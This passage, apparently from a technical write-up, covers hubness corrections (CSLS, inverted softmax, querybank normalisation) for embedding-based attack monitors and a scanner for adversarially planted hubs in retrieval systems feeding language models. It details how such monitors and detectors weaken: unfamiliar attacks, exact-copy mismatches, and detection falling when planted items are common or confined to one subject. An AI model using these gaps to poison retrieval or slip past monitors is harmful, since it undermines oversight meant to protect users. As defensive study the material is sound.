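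In the *MINER* image search, CSLS reduced the skewness from 2.35 to 1.80 and the share of images never retrieved from 1.6% to 0.4%. But the worst hub still appeared in 182 lists, down from 212. Another correction, applied to the piano terms, reduced the skewness from 1.12 to 0.58 for ada-002 but only from 1.97 to 1.63 for BGE.

Corrections that use a bank of queries can make results worse if those queries don't match the ones the system receives. Bogolin, Croitoru and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Cross Modal Retrieval with Querybank Normalisation*, using a system that finds videos from written descriptions. They compared CSLS with the inverted softmax, which divides the exponential of an item's scaled similarity to the query by the sum of the same exponential for every query in the bank. They also introduced a dynamic version, which applies the correction only when the query's top result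 was also a top result for some query in the bank. The table shows how often the correct video came first, using banks of 5,000 descriptions.

| Correction | Bank from the same collection | Bank of film descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.9% | 14.9% |
| CSLS | 16.8% | 13.4% |
| Inverted softmax | 17.1% | 11.6% |
| Dynamic inverted softmax | 17.0% | 14.9% |

With a larger bank, the dynamic version also reduced skewness on all four collections where Bogolin and colleagues measured it. On this collection, skewness fell from 0.94 to 0.51. *Hubness Reduction with Dual Bank Sinkhorn Normalization for Cross-Modal Retrieval* (2025) reports a newer method that reduces skewness further than the inverted softmax, which left some dominant hubs in place.

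A monitor's bank would probably consist of past requests, so it would represent new kinds of attack worst. The dynamic version is therefore safer, because it usually leaves the scores unchanged when the bank contains nothing relevant.

These corrections move the score further from a true distance. With CSLS, an exact copy of a request might have a similarity of 1 and an r of 0.90, which gives 1.10 before subtracting r(q). Another stored item with a similarity of 0.95 and an r of 0.75 would get 1.15 and rank higher. This breaks the most basic rule of distance, that nothing is closer to an item than an identical one. Such scores still often find better matches, which supports the view that good similarity scores needn't be distances. A monitor that uses CSLS should check for exact copies of known attacks separately.

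### Detecting planted hubs

People can also create hubs deliberately, so a monitor's developers may want to check who can add examples and whether any example turns up too often. *Adversarial Hubness Detector* (Habler, Narajala and colleagues, 2026) presents a scanner for search systems that supply documents to language models. The scanner runs thousands of sample queries and counts how often each item appears near the top of the results. It then measures how far each count is above the median, using a scale that a few extreme items can't distort. It also checks whether an item appears for many unrelated subjects, since an ordinary document usually appears only for its own.

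In two image collections of about 5,000 items, each with ten planted hubs, nine of the ten highest-scoring items were planted. Flagging the top 20 caught all ten planted hubs, but half of the alerts were false. When Habler and colleagues planted hubs that affected only one subject and added 15 harmless hubs that appeared everywhere, the top-ranked items were all harmless hubs. Scanning one subject at a time found every planted hub.

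The team also scanned a million ordinary web passages to see how many false alarms to expect. Only one passage in 1,000 scored above 5.0, and none reached 10, while planted hubs had scored between 13 and 17. But those hubs were planted in the smaller collections, so the comparison doesn't show what a planted hub would score among the million passages.

The scanner's basic count detects planted items by their contrast with normal ones, so it works less well as planted items become more common. Across five collections, its average AUROC was 100% when planted items made up at most 2% of the collection, but 82% when they made up 30%. For computer code, it fell to 62%. In a store of 100 prompts, three planted examples would exceed 2%.
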